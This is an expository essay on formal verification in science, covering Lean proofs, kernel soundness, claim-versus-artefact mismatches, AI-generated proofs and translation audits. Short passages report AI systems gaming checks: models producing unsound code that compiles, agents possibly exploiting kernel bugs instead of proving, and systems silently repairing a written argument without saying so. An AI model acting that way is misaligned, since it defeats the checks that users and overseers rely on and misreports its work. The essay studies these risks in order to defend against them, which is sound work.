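# Which parts of scientific research can be formally checked

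## What a formal check certifies

A formal check uses a program with known rules to test whether a statement, written in a formal language, follows from stated premises. Such programs date from 1968, when the Dutch mathematician N. G. de Bruijn designed Automath, the first software for checking general mathematical proofs. It eventually checked every proposition in a primer on the real numbers. The most widely used program today is Lean, which the computer scientist Leonardo de Moura released in 2013. Its users maintain a shared library, Mathlib, which contained 266,437 theorems by March 2026 (Freer and Subramanian, 2026, *Lean*).

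Demand for formal checks has grown with the output of AI systems. In October 2026, OpenAI released 719 AI-generated mathematics manuscripts. Eigner, Süli and Hollós (2026) report in *Trust, but verify, audit and attribute* that about 42% of the main results came with a version in Lean, and they doubt that human referees could read the whole release in any reasonable time. Most research, however, is not theorem proving. Scientists choose hypotheses, design experiments, take measurements, run statistics and argue about what the outcome means. How much of that work can be formally checked depends on what a check certifies, and mathematics is the simplest case.

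### A theorem about a one-bit cipher

A formal language is a notation with exact rules for what counts as a statement and for which steps may lead from one statement to another. Here is a complete theorem in Lean's language, adapted from an example that Freer and Subramanian use in teaching:

```
def enc (message key : Bool) : Bool := Bool.xor message key

theorem round_trip (message key : Bool) :
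    enc (enc message key) key = message := by
  cases message <;> cases key <;> rfl
```

The message and the key are single bits, each true or false, and `Bool.xor` returns true when the two differ. The first line defines the cipher. The next two lines hold the specification, the formal statement of what the proof has to establish: encrypting a message and then encrypting the result with the same key gives back the message. The last line is the proof, which computes the answer for each of the four combinations of message and key. If both bits are true, for instance, the first encryption gives false and the second gives true, which was the message.

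Lean is a proof assistant, software in which people write definitions, theorems and proofs so that a machine can check every step. It expands a written proof into a proof term, a full record of the logical steps, and passes that term to the kernel, the small part of the program that does the checking. Lean's logic treats each statement as a type, in the programmer's sense of a kind of object, and each proof as an object of that type. For example, a proof of "if P then Q" is a function that turns any proof of P into a proof of Q. The kernel therefore only has to check whether the proof term has the type that the theorem states.

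Finding a proof may take years, but checking a finished proof term is a routine calculation, and it is the same whether the term came from a student, a search program or a language model. Eigner and colleagues point out that an error in the search for the proof can make the check fail, but cannot make a false statement pass. People can therefore rely on a checked theorem from an AI system they would not otherwise trust.

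A formal check is reliable only if the checker is. Any tool used to verify the checker would itself need verifying, and *Proofs of Correctness in Mathematics and Industry* (Barendregt, 2007) concludes that this regress ends only if the last tool in the chain is simple. Lean's reference kernel has about 8,000 lines of code. As a further safeguard, a proof assistant can store the low-level proof in full so that an independent program can check it again later. *The de Bruijn criterion vs the LCF architecture* (Paulson, 2022) calls this the de Bruijn criterion.

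### The trusted base

The trusted base is everything whose failure could let a false theorem pass the check. For Lean, it includes the kernel, the logic the kernel implements (with three standard axioms), and the machine the kernel runs on. A user can print the axioms behind any theorem. The list also shows whether the proof relies on `sorry`, the placeholder Lean users write where a proof is missing.

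Ordinary users need little more than this. *Validating a Lean Proof*, in the Lean Language Reference, sets a stricter standard for proofs whose authors might cheat, and it includes unreviewed AI-generated proofs in that group. A language model can belong there without intending to deceive, since Freer and Subramanian warn that models find workarounds that make code compile even when they are unsound. For such cases *Validating a Lean Proof* recommends a tool called comparator. A trusted person writes the theorem's statement in a separate file. Comparator then builds the submitted proof in an isolated environment, confirms that it proves exactly that statement, and can check it with several independently written kernels.

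Even this defence has failed. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.2* (2026) describes a kernel bug, fixed on 28 July 2026, that let a malicious program get the kernel to accept a proof of any statement, and comparator did not prevent it. The *postmortem for lean kernel soundness bug 14576* traces the fault to a missing check on certain parameters in definitions. The code that exposed it, a bogus disproof of the Collatz conjecture, also passed a week-old version of nanoda, a separate kernel, because of an unrelated bug. Both bugs were programming errors, not flaws in Lean's logic, and an author could trigger the one in Lean's kernel only by bypassing the part of Lean that normally screens definitions.

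More kernels now exist to catch such errors. In November 2026 the Lean Kernel Arena, a public test bench, listed 36 checkers, some of which were variants of one another, and ran them on 97 invalid and 150 valid proofs. Lean's official kernel classified every proof correctly, but several others accepted at least one invalid proof. The risk of a kernel error matters for prize competitions and for AI systems that may be working against their users. When someone is trying to write a correct proof, a kernel error is much less likely than a formal statement that doesn't match the intended claim.

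### Claim, artefact and verdict

In *How to Believe a Machine-Checked Proof*, Pollack (1997) divided the question of whether to believe such a proof into two: whether it is a genuine derivation in the formal system, and whether it derives the theorem its author claimed. Eigner and colleagues extend this division to all kinds of tools, using three terms. The claim is what the author says, in words, formulas or tables. The artefact is the formal object the tool checks, such as a Lean theorem or a statistical script. The verdict is what the tool reports about the artefact, such as "proof accepted" or "p < 0.05".

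If a formal checking tool is sound, its verdict is correct for the artefact it checks. The tool can't establish that the artefact accurately represents the scientific claim, because it checks only the artefact.

Suppose a programmer claims that the cipher keeps messages secret and offers the round-trip theorem as evidence. If `enc` were redefined to ignore the key and return the message unchanged, the theorem would still be true and the kernel would still accept the same proof, although anyone could read the "encrypted" message. An artefact is faithful when it states the same thing as the author's claim. This one is not faithful, because the theorem states that the recipient can recover the message, while the programmer's claim was about secrecy.

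The mismatch can also come from an ordinary sentence that has more than one reading. Eigner and colleagues tested the claim that the largest value of x·e^(−x), for x at or above zero, is 0.37. The true maximum is 1/e, or 0.36788 to five places. Lean refuted the claim when 0.37 was read as exact and proved it when 0.37 was read as rounded. Only the author can settle which reading was meant. Additional tools do not help, since two systems that misread a sentence in the same way will agree. Faithful translation gets much harder with longer arguments. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) found in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* that accepted Lean code need not match the written proof it accompanies.

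The same gap exists outside mathematics. A statistics package may correctly compute a p-value from a data file after someone has removed the three patients who fared worst.

### Deduction and inference from data

In a deduction, the conclusion is contained in the premises. If every patient in a trial took the drug for twelve weeks, and a certain woman was one of those patients, then she took it for twelve weeks. Further information may show that a premise was false, but the conclusion still follows from the original premises.

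A formal check tests whether a conclusion follows from its premises, so it cannot certify an inference from observations to a general theory. Suppose four patients take a drug, their blood pressure falls, and their doctor concludes that the drug lowers blood pressure in adults. The conclusion could be wrong even if every observation is accurate, and a fifth patient may be enough to cast doubt on it. In *The Need for Verification in AI-Driven Scientific Discovery*, Cornelio, Ito and colleagues (2025) make a related distinction between formulas that merely fit a set of data and formulas that a program can derive from established theory. Many programs now produce formulas that merely fit the data, quickly and in large numbers.

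You can always turn an inference from data into a deduction by adding the missing link as a premise, a statement taken as given. Suppose a pilot trial gives four patients a drug and four a placebo, and the four largest falls in blood pressure all occur in the drug group. Assume that a lottery picked the drug group, with every set of four equally likely, and assume for the sake of argument that the drug has no effect on anyone. There are 8!/(4!·4!) = 70 ways to pick four patients out of eight, and only one of them selects the four with the largest falls, so the probability of the result is 1/70, or about 1.4%.

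Lean can check every step of the reasoning that shows how unusual the trial data would be if the drug did nothing. It does not follow that the drug works. To deduce a probability that it works, a statistician needs a further premise about how likely the drug was to work before the trial began. Each added premise extends the part of the argument that a machine can check, but doubt about the inference then becomes doubt about the premise.

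The premises that a formal check takes as given are sometimes wrong. In 1924 the astronomer Walter Adams announced a confirmation of the gravitational redshift, a shift in the colour of starlight that general relativity predicts. According to Cornelio and colleagues, both the measurements and the theoretical assumptions behind the announcement were flawed. A formal check that took both as given would not have detected these flaws.

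Mathematical proofs also rest on premises, called axioms, but mathematicians largely agree on them, and a theorem needs nothing beyond them. Cornelio and colleagues observe that the natural sciences have no agreed set of axioms, and that quantum mechanics and the theory of gravity are not consistent with each other. Anyone deriving a result in physics or pharmacology therefore has to name the theory they start from, and the derivation establishes its conclusion only for readers who accept that theory.

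### Three conditions for a formal check

An activity can be formally checked only if its result can be written in a formal language. In mathematics this is rarely an obstacle in principle. Barendregt and Wiedijk, in *The Challenge of Computer Mathematics*, hold that one language can express all thinkable mathematical concepts, algorithms and proofs. A blood pressure reading is a number, so it is also easy to write down, but no notation can guarantee that the nurse read the dial correctly.

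A formal check also requires a checker. It need not find proofs, and it may reject some true statements, but it must never accept an invalid argument. Lean's kernel meets this standard, barring bugs. A statistics package comes close for some purposes, but it computes with rounded numbers. Eigner and colleagues designed a procedure that runs each analysis in both Python and R and checks whether the outputs agree within a small tolerance. The procedure labels each claim "supported", "not supported" or "inconclusive", never "proved". Expert referees and language models that grade papers do not meet the standard, however good their record, because no known rules prevent them from accepting an invalid argument.

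Finally, people must be able to agree that the formal statement is the one they meant. For the round-trip theorem, a minute's reading is enough. Agreement is harder for "the drug is safe" because a cardiologist, a regulator and a patient might each propose a different formal statement, and checking one person's statement would not satisfy the other two people.

### A small drug trial, step by step

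The pilot trial of the blood pressure drug includes most of the activities of a research project. The table below lists them roughly in the order a team would carry them out. "Checkable" means that all three conditions hold with no premises beyond accepted mathematics. "Conditionally checkable" means that a machine can check the reasoning once the researchers grant premises that no formal check can establish. The sorting is provisional, and some rows are open to dispute.

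| Step | What a formal check could settle | What it leaves open | Provisional class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choose the hypothesis that the drug lowers blood pressure | Whether the hypothesis contradicts a stated theory | Whether it deserves a trial | Not checkable |
| Derive a dose from a model of how the body absorbs the drug | Whether the dose follows from the equations | Whether the equations describe these patients | Conditionally checkable |
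| Design the trial | The arithmetic behind the number of patients | Whether the patients, placebo and outcome measure suit the question | Not checkable |
| Prove that, with a fair lottery and an ineffective drug, the planned test gives a false positive at most 5% of the time | The entire theorem | Whether it is the theorem the team meant | Checkable |
| Treat the patients and record their blood pressure | Whether each entry has a permitted format and range | Whether the entries are true | Not checkable |
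| Analyse the data | Whether the code carries out the written plan | Whether the data are sound and the plan's assumptions hold | Conditionally checkable |
| Interpret the result | Whether a conclusion follows from listed premises | Whether the premises hold and which rival explanations the list omits | Not checkable |
| Judge the importance of the result | Very little | Whether anyone should care | Not checkable |

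The proof and the data analysis both depend on a fair lottery, but they fall into different classes. The theorem includes fairness as a condition ("if the lottery is fair, then..."), so it is true whether or not any real lottery was fair. The analysis draws a conclusion about eight actual people, which is justified only if their lottery was in fact fair.

In study design, the calculation of how many patients to recruit is conditionally checkable, given an assumed size for the drug's effect, but most of what makes a design good or bad is not part of that calculation. Interpretation could move up a class if attempts to write whole scientific arguments in Lean succeed.

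Of the entries in the last column, importance looks the most likely to stay there. It is a matter of judgment even in mathematics, where everything else is easiest to check. In the Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification*, the mathematician Alex Kontorovich notes that journals assess whether a paper's mathematics is correct and also whether it is interesting. Lean will certify that 17 plus 18 equals 35, but editors still have to judge whether the result is interesting.

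## Mathematical proofs

Mathematical proof is the one research activity that a machine can check from start to finish. For decades few mathematicians had their proofs checked this way, because writing a proof in a formal language took so long. *The part of Navier-Stokes no one is talking about* (2026) cites a rule of thumb of forty hours per page, even for undergraduate textbooks. Language models now do most of the formalization, and in 2026 they also began to solve open problems in large numbers.

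### Formal proof search

In a formal proof search, a program proposes proofs of a statement written in Lean, and Lean's kernel checks each one. The search succeeds when the kernel accepts a proof. One such search in 2026 settled 9 of 353 open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős (about 2.5%) and 44 of 492 conjectures from the On-Line Encyclopedia of Integer Sequences (about 9%). These fractions are small, but every success comes with a machine-checked proof.

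Success rates for answers in ordinary language are harder to interpret. *From Solvers to Research* (2026) discusses a project in which an AI system screened 700 Erdős conjectures and human experts evaluated its findings. The 13 successes included both new solutions and answers already in the literature, so 13 out of 700 is not the rate at which the system proved open conjectures. The 700 were also counted as open only because a database labelled them so, and formal searches can have the same problem.

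Someone has to write the formal statement of a problem before the search for a proof can begin. Many of these statements come from Formal Conjectures, a library of open problems in Lean that Google DeepMind maintains. *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), a test set of 68 conjectures, takes 50 of its statements from that library. When the library had several versions of a problem, one of the test's authors picked the version that seemed to represent it best.

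One problem, Hadwiger–Nelson, did not fit the format because it asks for a number, and a search needs a statement to prove or disprove. The problem asks how many colours it takes to colour the plane so that no two points at distance one have the same colour. Mathematicians know that the answer is 5, 6 or 7, so the authors wrote three conjectures, one for each candidate.

Formal statements can also be wrong. *h1* (2026) reports proofs of eight targets from Formal Conjectures, including the existence of a highly entangled quantum state shared by nine parties. Two of the eight, both conjectures about graphs, were proved only after their formal statements were corrected.

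### OpenAI's October release

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts written by an internal model, covering 372 problems. TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026) reports that OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems, so it published results on roughly one in eleven. OpenAI said the average result took three hours, according to Proofs and Prompts' *Human skepticism and formal verification* (2026).

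OpenAI withdrew three of the papers within a day (Retraction Watch, *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts*, 2026). That left the 719 that Eigner and colleagues counted. The three were withdrawn because of a sign error, and none of them came with Lean code. Lean's kernel would have rejected any proof that depended on the wrong sign.

Estimates of how much of the release has Lean proofs differ because they count different things. The figure in OpenAI's repository is about 42% of the main results. The mathematician Kevin Buzzard, in Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), gives a figure of around 45% of the papers, counting any paper that came with some Lean code. Of 290 theorems with code, Buzzard found about 38 for which the code does not state the paper's main theorem, though OpenAI never claimed that it did. For example, one manuscript announces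 a proof of Lech's multiplicity conjecture, an algebra problem open since 1960, but the main theorem in its Lean file is only Corollary 5.4 of the paper.

If the code states the main theorem and the kernel accepts the proof, the theorem is proved, even if the manuscript contains errors. The other papers rely on written arguments, and Eigner and colleagues quote the repository's warning that some of the unformalised results "could have issues".

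### The Riemann hypothesis

The Riemann hypothesis, proposed in 1859, concerns the points where the zeta function equals zero. Their positions determine how evenly the prime numbers are spread. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof, found with the company's model Claude, of the hypothesis and a generalisation of it.

Alpöge published no written proof, only a four-page note and 17 million lines of Lean. According to Cutts (2026) in *AI is turning math into a science*, the AI-generated draft ran to 250,000 pages, and Alpöge thought it wrong to dump that on other mathematicians. Cutts estimates that one person would need more than 13 working years just to read the Lean code, so the formal check had to take the place of a written proof.

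On 21 November, the Lean and Mathlib communities certified in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) that the statement and the proof were both correct. The verification took about a day and used four tests that Buzzard had set out in the post of 12 November. The Lean statement must mean what mathematicians mean by the hypothesis, the library must compile, its final theorem must be that same statement, and the proof must not exploit a bug in a checker.

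The meaning of the statement was easy to confirm because Mathlib already contained a formal statement of the Riemann hypothesis, which specialists in number theory and in Lean had examined carefully. Dozens of people then compiled the code and obtained the same exported proof. Two independent tools confirmed that the library's final theorem was exactly Mathlib's statement. Several checkers, written in different programming languages, accepted the exported proof, which contained no executable code that could interfere with them.

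Outsiders could repeat these checks. *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026) describes a separate check on servers at the University of Waterloo. All 175,187 files compiled, the theorems depended only on Lean's three standard axioms, and the independent kernel nanoda found no errors in the 1,484,729 declarations they rely on.

A second proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a 940-page draft written by a human, Alessandro Masullo, appeared on the same day. Torres (2026), in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, notes that readers using AI models reported problems in the draft within hours. Even if they had found none, experts would have needed months to read it before anyone could rely on it. The Lean proof was vastly longer, but its length hardly mattered because Lean checked it automatically.

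### Proving a statement and translating a text

Bastounis and colleagues distinguish two tasks that people call "autoformalisation". In the first, the theorem is already stated correctly in Lean, and the AI system has to find a proof that Lean accepts. It may use a written proof as a guide. In the second, the system has to translate an entire text, including its definitions, lemmas and arguments, without changing its meaning.

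A Lean proof of a theorem shows that the theorem is true, but not that the written proof is right. Bastounis and colleagues demonstrated this with the cubic p(x) = x³ − x² − x + 1 and the true claim that p(x) is never negative when x is at least −1. They gave a chatbot, GPT-6 Astra Ultra, a faulty proof based on the factorisation (x − 1)(x + 1)² and the claim that both factors are nonnegative. The correct factorisation is (x − 1)²(x + 1). When they asked the chatbot to write the argument in Lean, it returned a correct proof with the right factors. Lean accepted that proof, so an author who looked only at the result would have believed that the faulty argument had passed the check.

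The usual procedure encourages an AI system to correct errors in a written proof without reporting them. The system keeps revising its Lean proof until the kernel accepts it, and the kernel has no access to the written version. If the written argument is wrong, the system can succeed only by departing from it.

Eigner and colleagues distinguish two kinds of faithfulness. A formalisation is statement-faithful if it proves the author's claim with the same objects, hypotheses, quantifiers and numbers, and assumes that the same things exist. It is argument-faithful if it also follows the author's proof. Statement-faithfulness is enough to check whether the theorem is true, but an author checking their own derivation needs both.

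*LeanMarathon* (2026) describes a system in which the AI does not control the statements it has to prove. The system takes as input a paper and a separate file of target statements. In tests, it proved all seven target theorems from two papers on Erdős problems. The longest of the three resulting developments has 14,592 lines.

*The exponent $3/4$ for the exceptional sets of the equations $K/n=1/x+1/y+1/z$* (2026), a paper on writing fractions as sums of three unit fractions, has a more complete formalisation. Every lemma, proposition and theorem in the paper has a checked counterpart in the 25,504 lines of Lean. An appendix lists where the formal statements differ from the text. For instance, certain quantities in one statement range over the natural numbers instead of all the integers. A separate 122-line file restates the main results, so a reader can see what is proved without reading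 the rest.

### Mismatches that Lean accepts

In September 2026, OpenAI proved that solutions of the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids, can break down in finite time. This settled a Millennium Prize problem. OpenAI fully formalized its results in Lean, as Computational Complexity's *Navier-Stokes and Lean* (2026) reported the next day. Bastounis and colleagues then compared the code with the written paper.

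One mismatch concerns a lemma about a function F of two periodic variables. The lemma takes the solution of an equation with F on one side, written N⁻¹F, and bounds the size of its derivatives up to order m. The paper and the closest Lean theorem give different bounds:

- In the paper: ‖N⁻¹F‖ₘ ≤ Cₘ ‖F‖ₘ₊₄
- In Lean: ‖N⁻¹F‖ₘ ≤ Kₘ ‖F‖ₘ₊₅

The subscript on each norm is the number of derivatives it takes into account, and Cₘ and Kₘ are constants. The Lean version is weaker because it requires control over one more derivative of F. This difference arises because the two proofs sum different series, whose terms shrink as the inverse third power of the frequency in the paper and the inverse fourth power in Lean. A later bound, on the effect of pressure, also differs between the two proofs, in both its formula and its derivation.

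The dispute is over whether the code matches the written argument. Bastounis and colleagues do not claim that the written proof is wrong, and they accept that Lean code of this kind shows the theorem to be correct. The breakdown of solutions is therefore proved. However, the check does not establish the paper's sharper m + 4 estimate, so a mathematician who wants to use that estimate elsewhere has to verify it separately.

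Lean's conventions can also hide a mismatch. Bastounis and colleagues imagine a textbook that defines N, for a particular polynomial p, as the smallest natural number n for which p(n, x₁, x₂) = 0 has no solution in natural numbers. The textbook then sets r = 1/(N + 1) and states that (r + 1)² = r² + 2r + 1. If p is x₁ + x₂ − n, the equation has a solution for every n, namely x₁ = n and x₂ = 0, so neither N nor r exists.

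Lean accepts a translation anyway. The natural command for "the smallest element of this set" is `sInf`, which computes an infimum, and Lean defines the infimum of the empty set of natural numbers as 0. The code therefore sets N to 0 and r to 1, and the identity becomes a theorem even though the number N is supposed to represent does not exist. Lean's designers chose such default values for convenience, and the values are harmless to anyone who knows about them.

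A single wrong word can also lead to a proof of the wrong statement. If a translator reads "there are infinitely many odd numbers" but writes the Lean statement for "there are infinitely many prime numbers", Lean will still accept a correct proof, because the second statement is also true.

Mistranslations that happen to be true are more dangerous than false ones, which are easier to catch. Buzzard's Xena post gives a plausible version of Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean: for all natural numbers a, b, c and n with n ≥ 3, aⁿ + bⁿ ≠ cⁿ. Lean counts 0 as a natural number, so a = b = c = 0 is a counterexample. The statement compiles, but no proof of it ever will, and anyone who tries to prove it will soon discover the problem.

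Mistakes in translating mathematics into formal language can accumulate quickly. In spring 2026 Meta announced that it had translated 26 mathematics textbooks into about 500,000 lines of Lean, mostly relying on other AI systems to check that the meaning was preserved. Bastounis and colleagues quote a Lean user who examined a book for which Meta reported 56% of the target statements as formalised, and who could not find a formalised statement without a fatal error. In *How to Formalize All of Mathematics* (2026), Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues support large-scale formalisation but warn that doing it badly would probably cause lasting damage. A mistake in a shared library's definitions can spread to all the later work that uses them.

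### Why no program can always translate faithfully

Bastounis and colleagues also proved that the problem of faithful translation has no complete solution. They showed that it is, in general, harder than the halting problem, which is to decide whether a given program will ever stop on a given input. Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no program can solve the halting problem correctly in every case.

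The proof builds on the textbook example, using polynomials in more unknowns. To preserve the meaning of "the smallest n for which p = 0 has no solution", a translator must determine whether such an n exists. If it does not, the phrase refers to nothing and the translator should refuse to translate it. By the theorem, no program can determine this for all polynomials with nine or more unknowns besides n, even with an imaginary device that answers every halting question.

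The argument uses a result from work on Hilbert's tenth problem, which asked for a method of deciding whether a polynomial equation has whole-number solutions. For any program, there is a polynomial q(n, x₁, …, x₉) that equals zero for some natural numbers x₁, …, x₉ exactly when the program stops on input n. The equation q = 0 therefore has no solution for a given n exactly when the program runs forever on input n. A smallest such n exists exactly when the program runs forever on at least one input.

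The imaginary device is not enough. Suppose someone uses it to test input 0, then 1, then 2, and so on. The search will find an input on which the program runs forever if there is one. But if the program stops on every input, the search will never end, and the person can never conclude that no such input exists. Bastounis and colleagues add further layers of "for every" and "there exists" to the definition to obtain translation problems at every finite level of a standard scale of difficulty.

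So no translator that must always produce either a faithful translation or a refusal can be right about every possible text. This doesn't imply that any particular statement is impossible to translate correctly. For example, the polynomial x₁ + x₂ − n belongs to the same family, and one line of arithmetic settles its case. Programmers likewise prove that particular programs stop, although no method works for every program. Specialists could agree that Mathlib states the Riemann hypothesis faithfully because its version is a single short statement that uses definitions they know.

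A translator can also avoid the dilemma by reporting that it does not know, or by adding the existence of N to the Lean theorem as an explicit premise. The gap is then visible in the translation as an ordinary unproved mathematical statement. Both options are consistent with the theorem about translators, which covers only those that must either translate the text as it stands or declare it untranslatable.

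In practice, long definitions are a bigger obstacle than undecidability. The company Axiom has a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, which lists the building blocks of all finite groups. According to Buzzard, the statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions, many of them for the sporadic groups, which belong to no infinite family. He had not yet met anyone who claimed to have checked them carefully. A proposed Lean statement of the Hodge conjecture, an open problem in geometry, depends on more than 10,000 lines that are not in Mathlib.

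### A procedure for auditing translations

If no program can guarantee a faithful translation, a person has to be responsible for it. Eigner and colleagues designed an audit that limits that person's work to the decisions only a person can make.

The researcher writes down the claims before any tool runs, and the list is then frozen. The AI system may not replace a claim with an easier one, and it may not add a hypothesis or repair the author's argument without saying so. The code for each tool is written from the frozen wording, never from another tool's code, so that a misreading of a claim in one doesn't spread to the others. If a claim has two readings and one could be true while the other is false, both are treated as separate claims.

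The next step is back-translation. The auditor, which may be an AI system, translates each artefact back into plain language as literally as possible and compares the result with the claim. A literal translation might be "the code checks the identity for a = 2, b = 3 only", which would show that a single example had been presented as a general proof. The auditor sees only the frozen claims, the source text and the finished artefacts, and not the reasoning of the system that wrote the artefacts, because that reasoning might persuade it to read the code generously.

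Perturbation tests look for parts of the claim that the check never used. The auditor changes one hypothesis, constant or data item at a time and reruns the check. If the item should matter but the check still passes, something is wrong. In the textbook example, Lean would accept the proof with any other polynomial, because the identity holds for every number r. This would show the auditor that the proof has no bearing on whether N exists. A separate mechanical step searches for missing proofs, unexpected axioms and default values such as the infimum of the empty set.

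Each claim receives one of five verdicts. The examples in the table apply them to cases from this section and the previous one.

| Verdict | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Faithful | The audit found no difference from the claim | The round-trip theorem, for the claim that the recipient can recover the message |
| Proof-changed | The claim holds, but by a different argument from the author's | The cubic with the corrected factors |
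| Statement-changed | The artefact establishes something else | The estimate with m + 5 derivatives |
| Undecided | Nobody can yet say whether the artefact matches | A maximum of "0.37", before the author says whether it is exact or rounded |
| Not proven | A faithful attempt failed | A correct Lean statement whose proof still contains `sorry` |

When more than one verdict applies, the worst one counts. "Statement-changed" ranks as worse than "not proven" because readers would mistake a changed statement for an answer to the original question, whereas a failed proof leaves that question visibly open.

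Eigner and colleagues have followed only one small run of the framework, with two claims, so nobody knows how many mismatches the audit would miss on long papers. Back-translation can go wrong in the same ways as the original translation. Meta's textbook project suggests that leaving the whole audit to AI systems is risky.

Human reviewers make translation errors too. *A Human Audit of OpenAI's AI-Generated Mathematical Proofs* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) examined 18 assessments of ten results that OpenAI had announced in August 2026 and found no confirmed error in any main result. One assessment had reported a serious flaw, but the reviewer had refuted a formula that was not in the paper. The software that extracted the text from the PDF had dropped a bar over a symbol, which changed the probability of failure to the probability of success. Sienicki and Sienicki also distinguish the theorem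 in Lean from the theorem in the manuscript and from the achievement that OpenAI advertises.

Some proofs rest partly on computation. A mathematician may reduce a theorem to a long but finite calculation and then have a computer carry it out exactly. Tian and Narayanan (2026), in *From Formulation to Articulation*, grade the reduction and the calculation separately, and the proof as a whole gets the grade of its weakest indispensable part. The theorem therefore remains provisional if nobody has checked the reduction, even if the calculation is flawless.

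### DeMillo and Lipton's objections

The computer scientists Richard DeMillo and Richard Lipton have questioned the value of formal verification for nearly half a century. In *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs* (1979), written with Alan Perlis, they claimed that mathematicians come to trust a theorem through a social process. Colleagues find errors as they read the proof, discuss it, simplify it and use the result in their own work. They argued that formal proofs of program correctness could never earn that kind of trust, because they are so long and dull that nobody would read them. DeMillo and Lipton returned to the subject in 2026, with objections concerning specification, regress and utility.

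The specification objection is that people begin with an informal idea, and the step from there to a formal statement cannot itself be formal. The mismatches above show that this gap between claim and artefact is real. The objection is stronger for software than for mathematics, because the specification of a large program can be as complicated as the program, while the statement of a theorem is usually much shorter than its proof. Readers of the paper on unit fractions have to compare 122 lines with the text, rather than 25,504.

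The objection still largely holds for statements that depend on thousands of lines of definitions. Buzzard partly answers it by arguing that the best evidence that Axiom stated the classification of finite simple groups correctly is that its system proved it. If a definition had left out one of the sporadic groups, the list would have been incomplete and the theorem false, so the system could not have proved it. This reasoning works only for mistakes that make a statement false, because a mistake that weakened the statement would have made the proof easier.

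The kernel bugs of summer 2026 strengthened the regress objection, that every verifier would itself need verifying. *Riemann con leche* (Breitner, 2026) explains that AI models had become very good at finding such bugs, and that some people feared AI agents would exploit one instead of doing the proof. Breitner has not seen an agent try this without being asked.

Lean's developers responded by verifying the checker. Claude, supervised by Breitner, wrote a kernel called con-leche in Lean and proved that it can't accept a proof of a false statement, provided that ordinary set theory is consistent. The compiler that turns con-leche into a running program could still have faults, so a second version, con-ron, is written in Rust, with a proof that it follows the same checking algorithm. De Moura (2026) argues in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* that the same fault is very unlikely to occur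 in both compilers. Both kernels accepted the proof of the Riemann hypothesis.

The regress remains, because Lean's official kernel checked the proof about con-leche and all of these programs run on physical machines. But a false theorem would now have to pass several independent checkers, two of them proven sound, and most mathematicians already accept the remaining logical premise. Human refereeing has a regress too, since nobody certifies the referees, and no referee could have read the Riemann proof.

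The utility objection is about what a verified proof is good for. Part of it used to be about how much work formalisation took. OpenAI formalised its 166-page paper in 17 hours. *The part of Navier-Stokes no one is talking about* estimates that doing this by hand would have taken people 132,800 hours, on the rough assumption that a page of research takes twenty times as long as a page of a textbook.

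The rest of the objection is about understanding. A year before Alpöge's proof, the mathematician Jordan Ellenberg said that a huge Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis would not count as a proof, because the point of a proof is to produce understanding. In the Proofs and Prompts essay, Benjamin Friedman argues that deduction grew out of a dialogue between someone who defends a claim and a sceptic who resists it. In his view, Lean automates the sceptic's role, but a mathematician who relies on its certificate is appealing to authority and has not been through the doubts that build intuition.

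These arguments concern what mathematicians should want from a proof, and they give no reason to doubt a theorem that Lean has checked. Sometimes mathematicians want to know whether a theorem is true. Quanta Magazine (2021) reports that Peter Scholze, a leading mathematician, asked Lean users to check a proof with so many moving parts that he feared he had missed something. The check confirmed the proof. Formalisation can also expose errors that readers have overlooked, as it has in physics. A formal check does not show whether a true but unexplained theorem is important.

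Mathematicians have meanwhile begun to apply the social process that DeMillo and Lipton described to AI-generated proofs that people can read. One of OpenAI's August results was the construction of a non-sofic group, an infinite group that finite permutations cannot approximate. Sienicki and Sienicki report that Francesco Fournier-Facio soon used the same criterion to find a different source of examples, and that Kun and Thom studied the mechanism and derived more examples. Mathematicians have barely started this process with the Riemann hypothesis. Rubinstein's draft guide, written with the help of three AI systems, had reached 265 pages two days after the announcement. It reduces the hypothesis to one main inequality and that inequality to thirteen further hypotheses, none of which it proves outright.

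## Symbolic derivations in theoretical science

Theorists in physics and chemistry spend much of their time deriving equations from other equations. These derivations can be formally checked because their steps are mathematics, but the check is conditional on the starting point, which is usually a claim about molecules, fields or forces.

### From a derivation to a theorem

Krippendorf, Sarra and Tooby-Smith (2026), in *The Future of AI-assisted Physics*, trace formalised physics back more than a decade, through work on optical systems, special relativity and chemical physics. One early project in Lean dealt with adsorption, in which gas molecules stick to a surface. The simplest theory it covered was one that the chemist Irving Langmuir published in 1918.

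Langmuir pictured the surface as a grid of identical sites, each with room for one molecule. Let θ be the fraction of sites that are occupied and p the pressure of the gas. Molecules land on empty sites at a rate ka·p·(1 − θ) and leave occupied ones at a rate kd·θ, where ka and kd are constants. At equilibrium the two rates are equal, and solving for θ gives the formula in the textbooks. In Lean the derivation could look like this:

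```
theorem langmuir (ka kd p θ : ℝ)
    (hka : 0 < ka) (hkd : 0 < kd) (hp : 0 ≤ p)
    (balance : ka * p * (1 - θ) = kd * θ) :
    θ = ka * p / (kd + ka * p) := by
  have h : kd + ka * p ≠ 0 := by positivity
  rw [eq_div_iff h]
  linear_combination -balance
```

All the chemistry is in the premise `balance`. If molecules on the surface attract one another, they leave at a different rate than `balance` assumes, so the theorem is still true but no longer applies. The three premises above `balance` require the constants to be positive and the pressure not to be negative. A chemist would usually leave these conditions unstated, but the proof divides by kd + ka·p, and they are needed to prove in Lean that this sum isn't zero.

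The theorem does not mention gases or surfaces. It would hold equally well for commuters taking seats on a train because, as Krippendorf and colleagues point out, Lean does not track physical context.

### Starting where physicists start

Contributors to Physlib, the largest physics library in Lean, start with a model or a set of equations, as a physicist writing a paper would, rather than with axioms for all of physics. They then derive what follows. Someone can later derive the starting assumptions from a deeper theory, perhaps in some limit. For example, anyone who derived `balance` from statistical mechanics would get Langmuir's formula with no further work.

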